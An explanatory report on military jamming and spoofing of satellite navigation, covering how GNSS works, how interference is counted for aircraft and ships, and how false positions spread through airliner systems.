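# How military jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation affect civilian and autonomous transport

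## How satellite positioning works and how it is disrupted

A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is a group of satellites that broadcast timed radio signals, which a receiver uses to calculate its position and the time. The American GPS, the Russian GLONASS, the European Galileo and the Chinese BeiDou each cover the whole planet. They supply positioning, navigation and timing (PNT). Aircraft, ships, cars, farm machinery and surveyors use GNSS for positioning and navigation. Communication networks, power distribution and the systems that timestamp financial transactions need only the time, according to RDI (2019), the Dutch regulator for digital infrastructure.

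Armed forces rely on GNSS too, and they try to deny it to their opponents by jamming or spoofing. Jamming is radio noise that leaves a receiver with no position, and spoofing is the use of counterfeit signals to make it compute a false position or time. Both are called interference, and both are part of electronic warfare, the military use of radio signals to deny, deceive or exploit an opponent's systems. Civilians within range of the transmitter suffer the same effects, and this has become routine in some places. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes a notable increase in jamming and spoofing since February 2022, the month Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, particularly around the Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Middle East, the Baltic and the Arctic. Most of the aircraft and ships affected so far have had crews aboard who could notice that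 something was wrong, but ships, drones and road vehicles that steer themselves use the same signals.

### Position from travel time

Every GNSS satellite carries atomic clocks and continually broadcasts its position and the time the signal left. *GNSS Basic Observables* (Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares, 2011) describes how a receiver measures the signal's travel time. Each signal contains a ranging code, a pattern that the receiver can also generate. The receiver shifts its own copy in time until the two patterns match best, and the size of that shift is the travel time. Multiplying the travel time by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. A signal from a satellite 20,000 km overhead takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive.

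This measurement is sensitive to clock error because the departure time comes from the satellite's atomic clock and the arrival time from the receiver's own clock, typically a cheap quartz oscillator. Light travels 299,792,458 metres in a second, or almost exactly 300 metres in a microsecond, so a receiver whose clock is one microsecond fast will place every satellite 300 metres too far away. A quartz oscillator that is off by one part in a million gains or loses a microsecond every second.

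For this reason engineers call the measured distance a pseudorange, and write it as

R = ρ + c·δt + ε

where R is the measured range, ρ the true distance between satellite and receiver, c the speed of light, δt the error of the receiver's clock, and ε everything else. Sanz Subirana and colleagues spell out what "everything else" contains: the satellite's own clock error, delays in two layers of the atmosphere, delays inside the equipment at both ends, echoes from nearby surfaces, and plain receiver noise. Receivers can correct for several of these with models and with data from the satellites themselves. No such correction exists for δt, because nobody outside the receiver can tell how wrong its clock is.

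The receiver can solve for its clock error along with its position. The true distance ρ depends on the receiver's three coordinates, so each pseudorange gives an equation in four unknowns (x, y, z and δt). The documentation of GNSS-SDR, an open-source software receiver, sets up the problem this way. Solving for four unknowns takes four equations, so the receiver needs four satellites. With a perfect clock, three would be enough, because three spheres centred on the satellites' known positions meet at two points, one of which is usually far out in space.

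This works because the clock error is the same for every satellite. A clock that is a microsecond fast adds 300 metres to all four ranges, and the receiver can find the single correction that makes them agree on one point. It solves all four equations together, so no one satellite fixes the clock, although popular accounts often give that task to the fourth. The solution also provides accurate time, which is how a power grid can use GNSS as a clock. Errors that differ from satellite to satellite do not cancel in this way and carry over into the calculated position. The calculation depends entirely on arrival times and the contents of the broadcast messages, so a change to either affects the result.

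### Faint signals in a public format

GNSS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. The official GPS interface specification, *IS GPS 200N* (August 2022), puts the minimum received strength of the basic civil signal at −158.5 dBW (decibels relative to one watt), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. *GNSS compared to terrestrial signals*, a presentation on the website of the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, likens picking up such a signal to seeing a light bulb from 23,000 km away, and notes that the signal is weaker than the natural background radiation.

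A receiver can still find the satellite signal because the ranging code is known in advance. By matching that code over a long enough stretch, it can distinguish the signal from random noise. This works only up to a certain noise level, and the natural background is close enough to that limit that a modest amount of extra noise on the same frequency can disrupt reception. Dana Goward, president of the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, an American advocacy group, says in DW's *Navigation satellites guide the world — and its wars* (2026) that any radio noise near the frequency, accidental or malicious, can interfere with reception.

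Jamming works because satellite signals are faint, but spoofing also relies on the civil signals being public. The GPS specification publishes the civil code so that any manufacturer can build a receiver for it, which also makes the signal possible to imitate. Military users have a protected alternative, the Y-code, which replaces the open precision code when the system's anti-spoofing mode is on. Civilian receivers have mostly had nothing comparable. Christina Clausnitzer of the US Federal Aviation Administration says in the agency's briefing *GPS Interference* that the signal is neither authenticated nor encrypted, and that most devices "blindly trust" what they receive. Galileo has offered signed navigation messages on its open service since July 2025, but only receivers that can check the signatures benefit.

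### A missing position and a false one

*Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Zelinka, Kost and Hrúz, 2025) describes jamming as a strong signal that overwhelms or blocks the GNSS signals, so that the receiver can no longer determine its position. EASA's definition is a little wider, since it also covers reception that is degraded but not lost. Under spoofing, the receiver keeps working and correctly carries out the calculation set out above, but with counterfeit inputs.

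Meaconing is a related technique that uses genuine signals. *Characterization of the Multipath Situation Under Meaconing* (2026) defines meaconers as devices that intercept, amplify and rebroadcast GNSS signals. The copy reaches the receiver later than the original would have, so the receiver miscalculates the signal's travel time. Definitions differ on whether this counts as spoofing. RDI treats it as a separate but related technique, while a definition in the glossary of the US standards institute, NIST, covers both false and delayed signals if someone transmits them with intent to manipulate a computed position or time. That condition excludes accidents involving GNSS repeaters, which are ordinary commercial equipment but can mislead nearby receivers if badly placed.

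Jamming and spoofing are better understood as different failures than as degrees of the same problem. A jammed receiver stops giving a position, so the crew can see that it has failed and turn to other instruments. An automatic system can change over by itself; Zelinka and colleagues give a switch to inertial or terrain navigation as the normal response. A spoofed receiver triggers no such switch. As Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) write in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, spoofing "preserves apparent functionality while providing false coordinates". Everything connected to the receiver continues to use those coordinates, including equipment that the crew might otherwise use to check the position.

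The symptoms of spoofing that EASA lists for pilots include disagreement between navigation positions, an abnormal gap between ground speed and true airspeed, a clock that jumps, and a terrain warning with no terrain nearby. Nearly all of these are comparisons between GNSS and something that does not depend on it. Without such a comparison, a smooth and plausible false track looks the same as a true one.

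The danger of a false position depends partly on the size of the error, because large errors are easier to notice. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, gave DW the example of a navigation system that shows its user leaving Helsinki airport at 400 knots when the user is in a car outside Berlin. A person who sees this will discard the position and be left in much the same situation as someone with a jammed receiver, except that the false data may already have reached other equipment. Smaller errors are harder to detect. Malcolm Macdonald, a professor of satellite engineering at the University of Strathclyde, told DW of ships in the Strait of Hormuz that drifted into a country's territorial waters after spoofing had shifted their positions slightly. DW gives no specific case, but the mechanism is sound, because an error of a few hundred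 metres is enough to put a ship on the wrong side of a boundary and too small to look absurd on a chart.

### Integrity, and the systems that pass a position on

In navigation engineering, integrity is how far a position can be trusted, including whether the user gets a timely warning when it cannot be. A receiver that is usually right to within two metres but gives no warning when it is wrong by two kilometres has good accuracy and poor integrity. Jamming mainly takes away availability, and integrity survives as long as the receiver reports the loss promptly. Spoofing attacks integrity directly and can leave a receiver showing a position that has none.

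Two broadcast systems transmit a vehicle's GNSS position to others. One is the automatic identification system (AIS), which ships use to report their identity and position by radio to each other and to the shore. According to Raymaker and colleagues, the International Maritime Organization requires it on vessels above 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships. Each message contains the ship's identity, position, speed, course and voyage details, and ships send one every two seconds to three minutes, depending on their class and speed. AIS does not check the position, so if the ship's receiver has a false fix, the AIS transponder broadcasts it to everyone within range. Some crews also falsify their own AIS messages while their GNSS receiver is working correctly. People often call that spoofing too, but it involves no interference with GNSS.

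Aircraft similarly broadcast their position through automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast (ADS-B), which adds a quality rating called the navigation integrity category. EASA explains that the scale runs from 11, meaning that the aircraft is within 7.5 metres of its reported position, down to 0, where the uncertainty exceeds 20 nautical miles (37 km). The rating makes the report more useful than a position alone, but it comes from the aircraft's own equipment, so a convincing counterfeit signal can still produce a high rating. EASA's monitoring therefore treats low categories as a possible sign of jamming, and looks for spoofing by checking whether successive positions imply a physically impossible speed.

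Inertial navigation is the main alternative that neither sends nor receives signals. Sensors measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation, and a computer uses these measurements to estimate its position from a known starting point. Radio interference does not affect the sensors, but their small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts over time. Many aircraft therefore combine the two systems, using GNSS to correct the inertial estimate. EASA warns that spoofing may cause these hybrid positions to deviate, which means that the false signal can corrupt the system that should expose it.

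### Why armed forces interfere

GNSS began as a military project, and all four systems still serve both military and civilian users. Armed forces use them for logistics, mapping and planning, but it is their use in guiding weapons that draws interference. DW notes that cruise missiles and guided bombs steer by satellite, and that militaries use the same satellites to control drones. A cheap drone sent against a target hundreds of kilometres away has few other affordable ways to find it. If jamming cuts off its satellite position, the drone must rely on inertial sensors, which drift, or on whatever else it has aboard. Spoofing gives the drone a false position, which may send it off course. Both sides use jamming and spoofing in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

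Interference appeals to defenders partly because it covers an area. It needs no interceptor for each drone, and it can work against a drone that nobody has spotted. Covering an area also makes it indiscriminate, because a receiver on a ferry responds to noise or a counterfeit signal exactly as a receiver on a drone does. Governments rarely discuss such interference in public, but the Israeli military said in October 2023 that it had restricted GPS in active combat zones for operational reasons.

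Interference also has motives beyond countering drones and guided weapons. DW mentions that spoofing could hide the movements of Russia's "shadow fleet", the tankers that help it evade sanctions on its oil. Some governments accuse others of deliberately disrupting civilian traffic, which the accused deny. Goward argues that Russia and China have ground-based systems to back up GNSS and that the West does not. If he is right, a country with a backup can disrupt signals around its own borders with less harm to itself than to its neighbours.

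### How far one source on the ground can reach

Radio waves at GNSS frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits how far a source on the ground can reach. The glossary entry ATIS's *radio horizon range (RHR)*, from an American telecommunications standards body, gives the usual formula. It treats the Earth as a third larger than it is, to allow for the slight downward bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. In metric units it comes to

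d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is the greatest distance in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. Take a source 25 metres above the sea, and vary only the height of the receiver:

| Receiver | Height | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.5 m | 26 km |
| Ship | 25 m | 41 km |
| Small drone | 100 m | 62 km |
| Airliner on approach | 900 m | 144 km |
| Airliner at cruise | 10,000 m | 433 km |

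These are upper limits. Hills shorten them, unusual weather can change them in either direction, and a signal may become too weak to interfere long before it reaches the horizon. But the difference in range explains much about who is affected by spillover. The signal can reach the airliner at more than ten times the distance at which it can reach the ship, and because area grows with the square of distance, the region in which the airliner is exposed is about 110 times as large. An aircraft flying straight across that region at 850 km/h would take an hour.

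Pilots can lose GNSS over a country where drivers and harbour masters notice nothing. The source can be up to 433 km away, further than from Tallinn to Stockholm, so it may well lie in a different country. This range also makes the source hard to locate from a single report. When one airliner loses its position at cruising height, a ground source, if there is one, could be anywhere inside a circle larger than metropolitan France.

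## How interference is measured and what the counts mean

Published counts of interference mix up four quantities: exposure, detected events, reported events and harm. Exposure is how many aircraft or ships pass within reach of a transmitter. A detected event is one that somebody later finds in recorded data, and a reported event is one that a pilot or ship's officer chose to write up. Harm is a consequence such as a diversion, a grounding or an injury. News stories tend to call all of these "incidents". An airliner crossing the Black Sea may be exposed, detected and reported without any harm, or it may be exposed and appear in no statistics.

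Nobody measures exposure directly over large areas. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (Kriezis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that satellites can detect and locate interference anywhere on Earth, but continuously monitoring even a small region takes a great many of them. Ground stations are expensive; the nine around Madrid's airport cost millions of euros. Most of the large counts therefore come from data that aircraft and ships transmit or record for other purposes.

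### Aircraft with a poor position

EASA ranks affected airspace by the navigation integrity category that aircraft broadcast through ADS-B. The scale runs from 0 to 11, and EASA sets the boundary between good and bad values at 7, which corresponds to an uncertainty of about 370 metres under the ADS-B standard. For each flight information region (a block of airspace managed by one provider), EASA divides the number of aircraft with a bad value by the total number of aircraft that day. It then averages the daily ratios over 7 and 30 days to distinguish persistent interference from brief interference.

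Several conditions guard against false alarms. The region must have enough traffic, several aircraft must have trouble in the same area, and each of them must have broadcast a good value for long enough earlier in the flight. The last condition excludes aircraft with faulty equipment, and presumably also those that take off inside an affected area and never have a good signal. To detect spoofing, EASA relies on its check for impossible speeds. It compares all the results with reports from pilots and controllers.

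On 25 November 2026 the ranking had 43 regions for the past week and 49 for the past month. The top ten were:

| Rank | Past 7 days | Past 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ankara | Ankara |
| 2 | Emirates | Yangon |
| 3 | Yangon | Lahore |
| 4 | Lahore | Sofia |
| 5 | Jeddah | Bucharest |
| 6 | Bucharest | Jeddah |
| 7 | Sofia | Istanbul |
| 8 | Novosibirsk | Tbilisi |
| 9 | Istanbul | Warsaw |
| 10 | Tbilisi | Baghdad |

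Most regions around the Baltic rank lower. Over the month, Tallinn was 13th, Helsinki 17th, Vilnius 19th and Riga 26th. The Emirates region is second for the week but absent from the monthly list. A sudden surge does not easily explain this, because a week bad enough for second place should still lift the region's monthly average above that of Kuwait, in 49th place.

The table ranks regions without giving their ratios, so Ankara could be far ahead of Yangon or barely ahead. Because EASA divides by traffic, a quiet region where 40 of 100 aircraft have bad values ranks above a busy one where 300 of 2,000 do, although the busy one has more than seven times as many affected aircraft. As the agency describes it, the calculation doesn't account for how long the bad values last, so an aircraft with two minutes of them counts as much as one with an hour.

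The underlying data also have gaps and false alarms. Kriezis and colleagues point out that disturbances in the ionosphere and a poor view of the satellites lower the same quality values, and that ADS-B covers only areas with dense, well-monitored air traffic. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, and none of its mainland regions appears in either list, despite heavy jamming in the war.

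Aircraft can also show signs of interference after they have left the affected area. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, examined about 370,000 flights for its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) and found that receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover after interference. An airliner flies about 400 km in that time, so it may broadcast bad values over a country where nobody is transmitting interference. This may be why IATA includes the airspace of Iceland and Greenland in its list of affected regions.

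### Ships that make impossible movements

In September 2026, Raymaker and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published the fullest measurement of interference at sea. They searched AIS data for movements that no ship could make. Their main data came from Spire Global, a company that collects AIS signals by satellite, and covered more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025.

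The researchers first excluded anything that stayed within a circle of 500 metres' radius, such as moored transmitters. They ran each remaining track through a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements. Assuming constant speed and heading, the filter predicts a ship's position at the next message, then corrects the estimate when the message arrives. It restarts after a gap of more than seven minutes between messages, because predictions over longer gaps would be poor. The researchers counted a position as anomalous if it was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was on land more than 1 km from the water.

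Real ship movements fall well within these limits. A vessel doing 20 knots covers less than 2 km in three minutes, the longest normal interval between messages. Even if it reversed course immediately after one message, it would be less than 4 km from its predicted position at the next. Common container ships have design speeds of 19 to 25 knots, and fast patrol boats have sprint speeds of 35 to 45. Ordinary satellite and timing errors can reach hundreds of metres, but not kilometres.

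An episode requires at least 70% of a ship's positions within 30 minutes to be anomalous, and it ends only after two hours without an anomaly.

A long episode could still come from a broken transponder or a crew falsifying its own AIS, so the researchers compared ships with each other. For each episode, they drew a line from the last good position before it to the first good position after it, then marked where lines from different ships crossed. They identified a candidate zone wherever at least five crossings lay within 50 km of one another, a distance they chose because it is roughly how far away a source on shore can interfere with a ship. This step excluded ships whose episodes never coincided with another ship's.

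The first stage produced 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, or 0.7% of the total, and 31,328 hours of impossible navigation. These counts come from before the comparison between ships, so they include cases caused by broken transponders and falsified AIS. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. Just over half of the flagged ships had only one episode, while 8% had twenty or more.

The comparison between ships then yielded 31 zones, which Raymaker and colleagues graded by the strength of the evidence for spoofing:

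| Grade | Evidence | Zones |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated (13) | Distinctive pattern and outside confirmation | East Asian seas (6), Black Sea (4), Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz |
| Newly identified (9) | Distinctive pattern only | North Sea and Baltic (5), Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
| Suggestive (9) | Anomalies common to several ships, but a less distinctive pattern | Chinese and Russian rivers (7), Celtic Sea, Adriatic |

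The widely repeated figure of 22 zones combines the 13 corroborated zones with the nine newly identified ones. It appears in the headline of *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), a post by Goward's foundation, RNTF. The 13 corroborated zones are well supported and alone involve more than 1,000 vessels. The evidence for the nine newly identified zones is more mixed.

Interference in the Baltic zones was already known. OPSGROUP, a network for international flight operations, brought together 950 pilots, controllers and engineers to produce its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which noted spoofing of aircraft over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The evidence for a zone off Norway looks much weaker. That zone has no regular shape and only one short burst of activity, as do the Celtic Sea and Adriatic zones that the researchers graded as only suggestive. The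 researchers call all 31 zones "persistent", but this overstates the case for nine of them, which had just one peak lasting less than three days.

### The lower and upper counts

For each region, Raymaker and colleagues give a lower and an upper count of vessels. The lower count uses the 70% rule, and the upper count includes every ship with at least one position that fails a test.

| Region | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper ÷ lower |
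|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | 902 | 2,297 | 2.5 |
| Israel and the Red Sea | 58 | 1,002 | 17 |
| Canary Islands (peak) | 7 | 403 | 58 |
| Panama Canal (peak) | 9 | 559 | 62 |
| Gulf of Mexico (peak) | 13 | 1,196 | 92 |

In the Black Sea the two counts are fairly close, because many ships there received false positions for long stretches. In the Gulf of Mexico the count is either 13 or 1,196 vessels, depending on whether it includes those with only a few bad positions, and both figures are accurate. The researchers found the same Gulf event, on 31 December 2024, in free data from the American ocean agency NOAA, with counts of 10 and 634. The event was therefore not an error in one company's feed, but its cause remains unknown.

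Neither number is a strict bound. The lower one leaves out any shift of less than 5 km, any episode shorter than half an hour and any false signal that reached only one ship. It would have left out the slight displacements into territorial waters that Macdonald described. It could also contain mistakes, and nobody knows how many, because there is no independent record of all these ships' true positions. The study's peer reviewers raised the same objection.

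Without such a record, the researchers tested their method in two other ways. They ran the first stage on 22 of the world's busiest ports, where they knew of no reported spoofing, and it flagged fewer than 1% of vessels in each. This result is less reassuring because the ports include Hong Kong and Shenzhen, and the centre of one corroborated zone is within a few dozen kilometres of both. They also varied the settings. All 31 zones remained when they changed the 5 km limit to 2 km or 10 km, but only 17 remained when they raised the 70% rule to 90%. Tests like these can show that a map does not depend on one arbitrary number, but not that the map is correct.

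The study's AIS data have other limits. A jammed ship leaves a gap in the data, and the study does not count gaps, so it can't be used to estimate how common jamming is at sea. The data cover about ten weeks of one winter. They also show where receivers gave wrong positions, but not the source of the false signal.

### Three seas

In the Black Sea, the false positions clustered around Sevastopol, Sochi and Novorossiysk, with relatively few near Odesa or the Romanian port of Constanța. Ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles, sometimes for days, and occasionally to jump hundreds of kilometres. The cruise ship *Astoria Grande*, which can carry about 1,700 people, left an almost unreadable track off Sochi.

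Off Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to jump together to Queen Alia International Airport, which serves Amman, Jordan. OPSGROUP had noted that on 24 August 2024 the false position given to aircraft around Cyprus changed from mostly Beirut to mostly Amman. Separate sets of data thus showed ships and aircraft at the same wrong airport, and only spoofing over a wide area explains that well.

Raymaker and colleagues also matched the peaks off Gaza to escalations in the war. They suspect that air defence caused the peaks, but call this a hypothesis. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they mark nine events in about ten weeks. With roughly one event a week, a peak would usually fall near one even by chance.

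In the Red Sea, the reported positions of ships near Port Sudan jumped from their true locations onto straight lines tens of kilometres long. This happened to the bulk carrier *Charmous* on 21 January 2025, and to at least 11 other vessels within 50 km at overlapping times. In May, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground off Jeddah, on the opposite coast, after its reported track shifted onto such a line. The false latitudes in January and May agree to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about a metre. Such a close match is very unlikely to be chance. The most likely explanation is that the same source was still operating, or had resumed, four months later.

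### How much goes unreported

All the counts so far come from machines, but many of the best-known totals in aviation come from reports by people, who leave out most of the interference. Berz (2026), who heads navigation at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, compared the two kinds of count in *GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats*, presented at a workshop of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. In an airspace that the slides do not name, pilots reported from 2.6% to 8.1% of the events that monitoring detected between December 2025 and May 2026.

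In December, monitoring detected 1,171 cases of jamming and 397 of spoofing, 1,568 in all, and pilots filed 41 reports, about one for every 38 events. In March, monitoring detected 1,174 events and pilots filed 94 reports, about one for every 12. Detected interference had fallen by a quarter, but anyone who had only the reports would conclude that it had more than doubled (up 129%).

The ratio of reports to detected events tripled within three months, so one cannot correct for underreporting with a constant factor. Applying March's ratio to December's 41 reports would give an estimate of about 510 events, a third of the number detected. The ratio is also slightly imprecise, since two pilots may report the same event and the detection method will have errors.

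Pilots have reasons not to report jamming. In some airspace they meet it on every flight, and the reports had become a burden for everybody who had to process them. EASA guidance now lets airlines leave out jamming that had no effect on safety, on the grounds that ADS-B data give a fuller picture, but still asks them to report every case of spoofing. This is sensible, but it makes the number of reports an unreliable measure of trends. As airlines adopt the guidance, reported jamming will fall and spoofing will make up a larger share of reports, even if the interference itself does not change.

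### Where the totals come from

IATA alone has two sets of figures, which articles often confuse. One comes from incident reports that airlines send in, and the other from flight data in which the aircraft recorded a loss of GPS, whether or not anyone reported it.

*GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025), a presentation by IATA's regional head of safety, gives both airline reports and aircraft recordings for January 2023 to September 2024. Airlines reported 36,253 events, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. Aircraft recorded 998,073 losses of GPS, or 79.85 per 1,000 flights, about a hundred times the rate. Estimates of how often interference happens can therefore differ widely depending on which count is used. The ratio between the two rates is not the share of interference that airlines report, because the two collections cover different flights and a receiver can lose GPS for reasons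 other than interference.

The growth rates have the same problem. When IATA (2025) announced its annual safety report, it said that spoofing "incidents" rose by 500% from 2023 to 2024. In Faqir's slides, 500% is the rise in reports per flight, and the number of reports rose by 375%. The two figures probably differ because the 2024 data stop in September, so the count compares nine months with twelve. The per-flight rate is the fairer comparison, but it is still based on reports and has all the weaknesses just described.

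OPSGROUP used an unrelated 500% figure for the rise in spoofed flights during 2024, from 300 a day to 1,500, which is an increase of 400%. The daily counts come from algorithms that the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and SkAI Data Services ran on ADS-B data. So does the much-quoted total of 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024, or about 1,300 a day. OPSGROUP warned that ADS-B does not reveal all spoofing and that the true number could be much higher.

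Later publications give different numbers for the same data. UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Electronic Warfare* (2024), a note from a research group at the University of Texas, repeats the *Wall Street Journal*'s figures of a few dozen flights a day in February 2024 and more than 1,100 in August. OPSGROUP reported 300 a day by January. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic control providers, cites the OPSGROUP report for a rise to more than 3,000 a day. That is double the figure in the report's text, and the guide describes it as jamming and spoofing combined.

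EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, a news story from November 2026, credits ICAO with counting 36,253 events, which is exactly IATA's figure. ICAO compiles its Middle East safety report partly from data that IATA supplies, which is presumably why the story attributes the figure to ICAO. The story also attributes OPSGROUP's 41,000 flights to an ICAO working group. Adding the IATA, OPSGROUP and ICAO totals would count one set of airline reports twice and mix reports with flights.

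Traced back to their origins, the main totals are these:

| Total | What it counts | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,253 | Reports from airlines | Jan 2023 – Sept 2024 | IATA incident reports, in Faqir |
| 998,073 | GPS losses in flight data | Jan 2023 – Sept 2024 | IATA flight data, in Faqir |
| About 1.5 million | GPS losses in flight data, on 30.7 million flights | Aug 2021 – Dec 2025 | IATA |
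| 41,000 | Flights with spoofing, as estimated from ADS-B | 15 July – 15 Aug 2024 | OPSGROUP |

Even figures from a single programme can conflict. IATA (2024) reports just over 580,000 losses on 18.4 million flights between August 2021 and June 2024. Faqir gives a much higher count, 998,073, for a shorter period of 21 months, 18 of which fall within IATA's period. Faqir's rate of nearly 80 losses per 1,000 flights is also higher than any annual rate IATA now gives for 2021 to 2025, the highest of which is 57.1. Different definitions of a loss or different selections of flights could explain these discrepancies.

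Late data can also change the published rates. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2024), an earlier edition of the same risk assessment, gave a rate of 30.8 losses per 1,000 flights for 2023. By February 2026, IATA had raised that figure to 39.9. The latest figures suggest that losses levelled off, at 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025, but the 2025 figure is provisional, and the same percentage increase would bring it to about 74.

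AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* gives IATA's newest comparison, in which reported jamming was 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023 and reported spoofing was 193% higher. If spoofing reports were already up 375% in 2024, they must have fallen sharply in 2025. Spoofing may have declined, pilots may have grown tired of reporting it, or IATA may have changed its calculation. The flight data cannot show which explanation is right, because IATA is still developing a way to identify spoofing in them.

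None of these totals measures harm. The nearest thing to a statistic on harm is IATA's (2025) finding that interference played no part in any accident in the Middle East and North Africa in 2024. But IATA counts only accidents that involve a death or major damage, and it excludes events connected with conflict zones, which it treats as security matters. For events short of an accident, Faqir reports 15,023 ground-proximity warnings, or 1.2 for every 1,000 flights, that aircraft recorded while cruising, when they should have been too far above the ground to trigger one. The number of these warnings more than tripled over the period.

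## What missing and false positions do to aircraft

OPSGROUP counted at least 16 essential airliner systems that depend on GPS in some way, including the clock, the terrain warning and the weather radar. The effects depend on whether the receiver has lost its position or has a false one.

Jamming has fairly predictable effects. The crew can no longer navigate or fly an approach by GPS, the aircraft stops broadcasting a reliable position, and the terrain warning system can no longer warn of terrain ahead. Inertial and radio navigation still work, and the vast majority of airports have an approach that does not need satellites. Spoofing can cause all the same losses, but it also feeds false data to other aircraft systems. Pilots can set the navigation computer to ignore GPS, but they have no switch that isolates the receiver from the other systems.

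### How a false position spreads

In the summer of 2024, false signals over the western Black Sea mostly gave aircraft the position of Simferopol airport in Crimea. Crews often saw a period of jamming before the GPS position jumped, typically by 110 to 370 km or more.

The receiver passes this false position to the flight management system, the computer that combines the available sensors into one position and guides the aircraft along its route. Newer versions favour whichever sensor reports the highest accuracy, and a spoofed receiver can report very high accuracy. If the computer accepts the false position, the map display shifts, and the autopilot steers to bring the computed position back onto the route, which takes the real aircraft off it. A large jump in position often sets off warnings, but OPSGROUP also describes aircraft that drifted or turned without their crews noticing until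 a controller told them.

The computer can fall back on distance measuring equipment (DME), a network of radio beacons on the ground. It can calculate the aircraft's position from the distances to two or more beacons, without satellites. But it chooses beacons from a database according to how close they are to the aircraft's estimated position. If that position is false, the computer rejects the beacons that are actually nearby as too distant, so the GPS error disables the backup too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several systems that people had assumed to be independent.

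Inertial navigation should also work independently of GPS, and on older aircraft it does once in flight. Spoofing can mislead these self-contained units only on the ground, if they take their starting point from a false GPS position. The hybrid units that appeared around 2010 use GPS to correct their position, so a false GPS position can corrupt them even in flight. They still calculate a purely inertial position as well, so the aircraft may have a good position on board while the navigation computer uses a bad one. If the other sources fail, the computer falls back on dead reckoning, which extrapolates from the last known position using speed and heading.

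GPS also sets the aircraft's clock, and spoofing has moved the date into the past and well into the future. This disrupts the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange by data link, because the messages carry a time from that clock. The network that serves continental Europe compares the aircraft's time with its own and may disconnect an aircraft whose clock is wrong. The system common over the oceans may mark a message as delayed, but the crew can still answer it. Pilots who lose the data link have to use voice radio, which takes more of the controller's time and reduces the number of aircraft a sector can handle.

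ADS-B takes its position from GPS alone, even when the aircraft has a better position from another source. A controller with radar may therefore see the same aircraft in two places, and a controller with only ADS-B may see it in the wrong place.

The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, is less affected. OPSGROUP found that it works normally for traffic within 40 nautical miles (74 km). But CANSO lists 24 reports of TCAS problems from one region in 2024, possibly because terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts, so a false one can suppress a genuine instruction to avoid another aircraft.

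The terrain warning system has a basic part and an enhanced part. The basic part uses a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, and spoofing does not affect it. The enhanced part detects high ground ahead by comparing the aircraft's position and altitude with a terrain database. It takes the altitude from GPS, so a false value can make the aircraft appear level with mountains far below it and may trigger a loud "pull up" warning at cruising height. Some weather radars take GPS data from the same computer, and after spoofing, crews have reported large storm clouds straight ahead that did not show on the screen. Some crews tried to spot the storms by their lightning instead.

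### Errors that outlast the signal

Problems can continue after an aircraft leaves the affected area. Each satellite broadcasts data about its orbit, which the receiver stores and uses until they expire. If the receiver has stored false data dated in the future, it may keep them even after it picks up genuine signals again, because the genuine data appear older.

In the worst case that OPSGROUP describes, the receiver seems to recover at first because it has good data for the satellites overhead. Over the next few hours, those satellites set and others rise. The receiver's stored data for the new satellites are false, so the position it calculates gets steadily worse. An ordinary restart does not clear the false data, so the receiver needs a full reset. Airlines have had to send some receivers back to the manufacturer.

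OPSGROUP's example is United Airlines flight 83 from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The aircraft met spoofing early on, and its reported track was erratic for the rest of the flight, with jumps that neither a healthy GPS receiver nor a smoothly drifting inertial system would produce. The same flight had a normal track on 22 May. False data stored in the receiver would explain the difference, but OPSGROUP inferred this from the shape of the track and did not examine the receiver's memory.

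An analysis by SkAI Data Services, which Berz presented at the ICAO workshop, shows roughly how common lasting effects are. It followed 397 transatlantic flights that first encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% broadcast a navigation integrity category of 7 or higher, which EASA counts as good, once they had left the affected area. About 10%, or some 40 aircraft, were still broadcasting 0, the worst value, when they entered oceanic airspace, roughly 3,000 km and more than three hours after leaving the Black Sea. The remaining flights recovered at various points over Europe.

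The 74% probably overstates full recovery, because a receiver that seems normal may still hold false data that cause trouble later. The figure also covers only position, and an aircraft can broadcast a good position while its clock or terrain warning is still wrong.

The terrain warning system can be one of the last to recover. Its computer may keep a false altitude after the receiver is working properly again, so a false alarm may not come until the descent to the destination.

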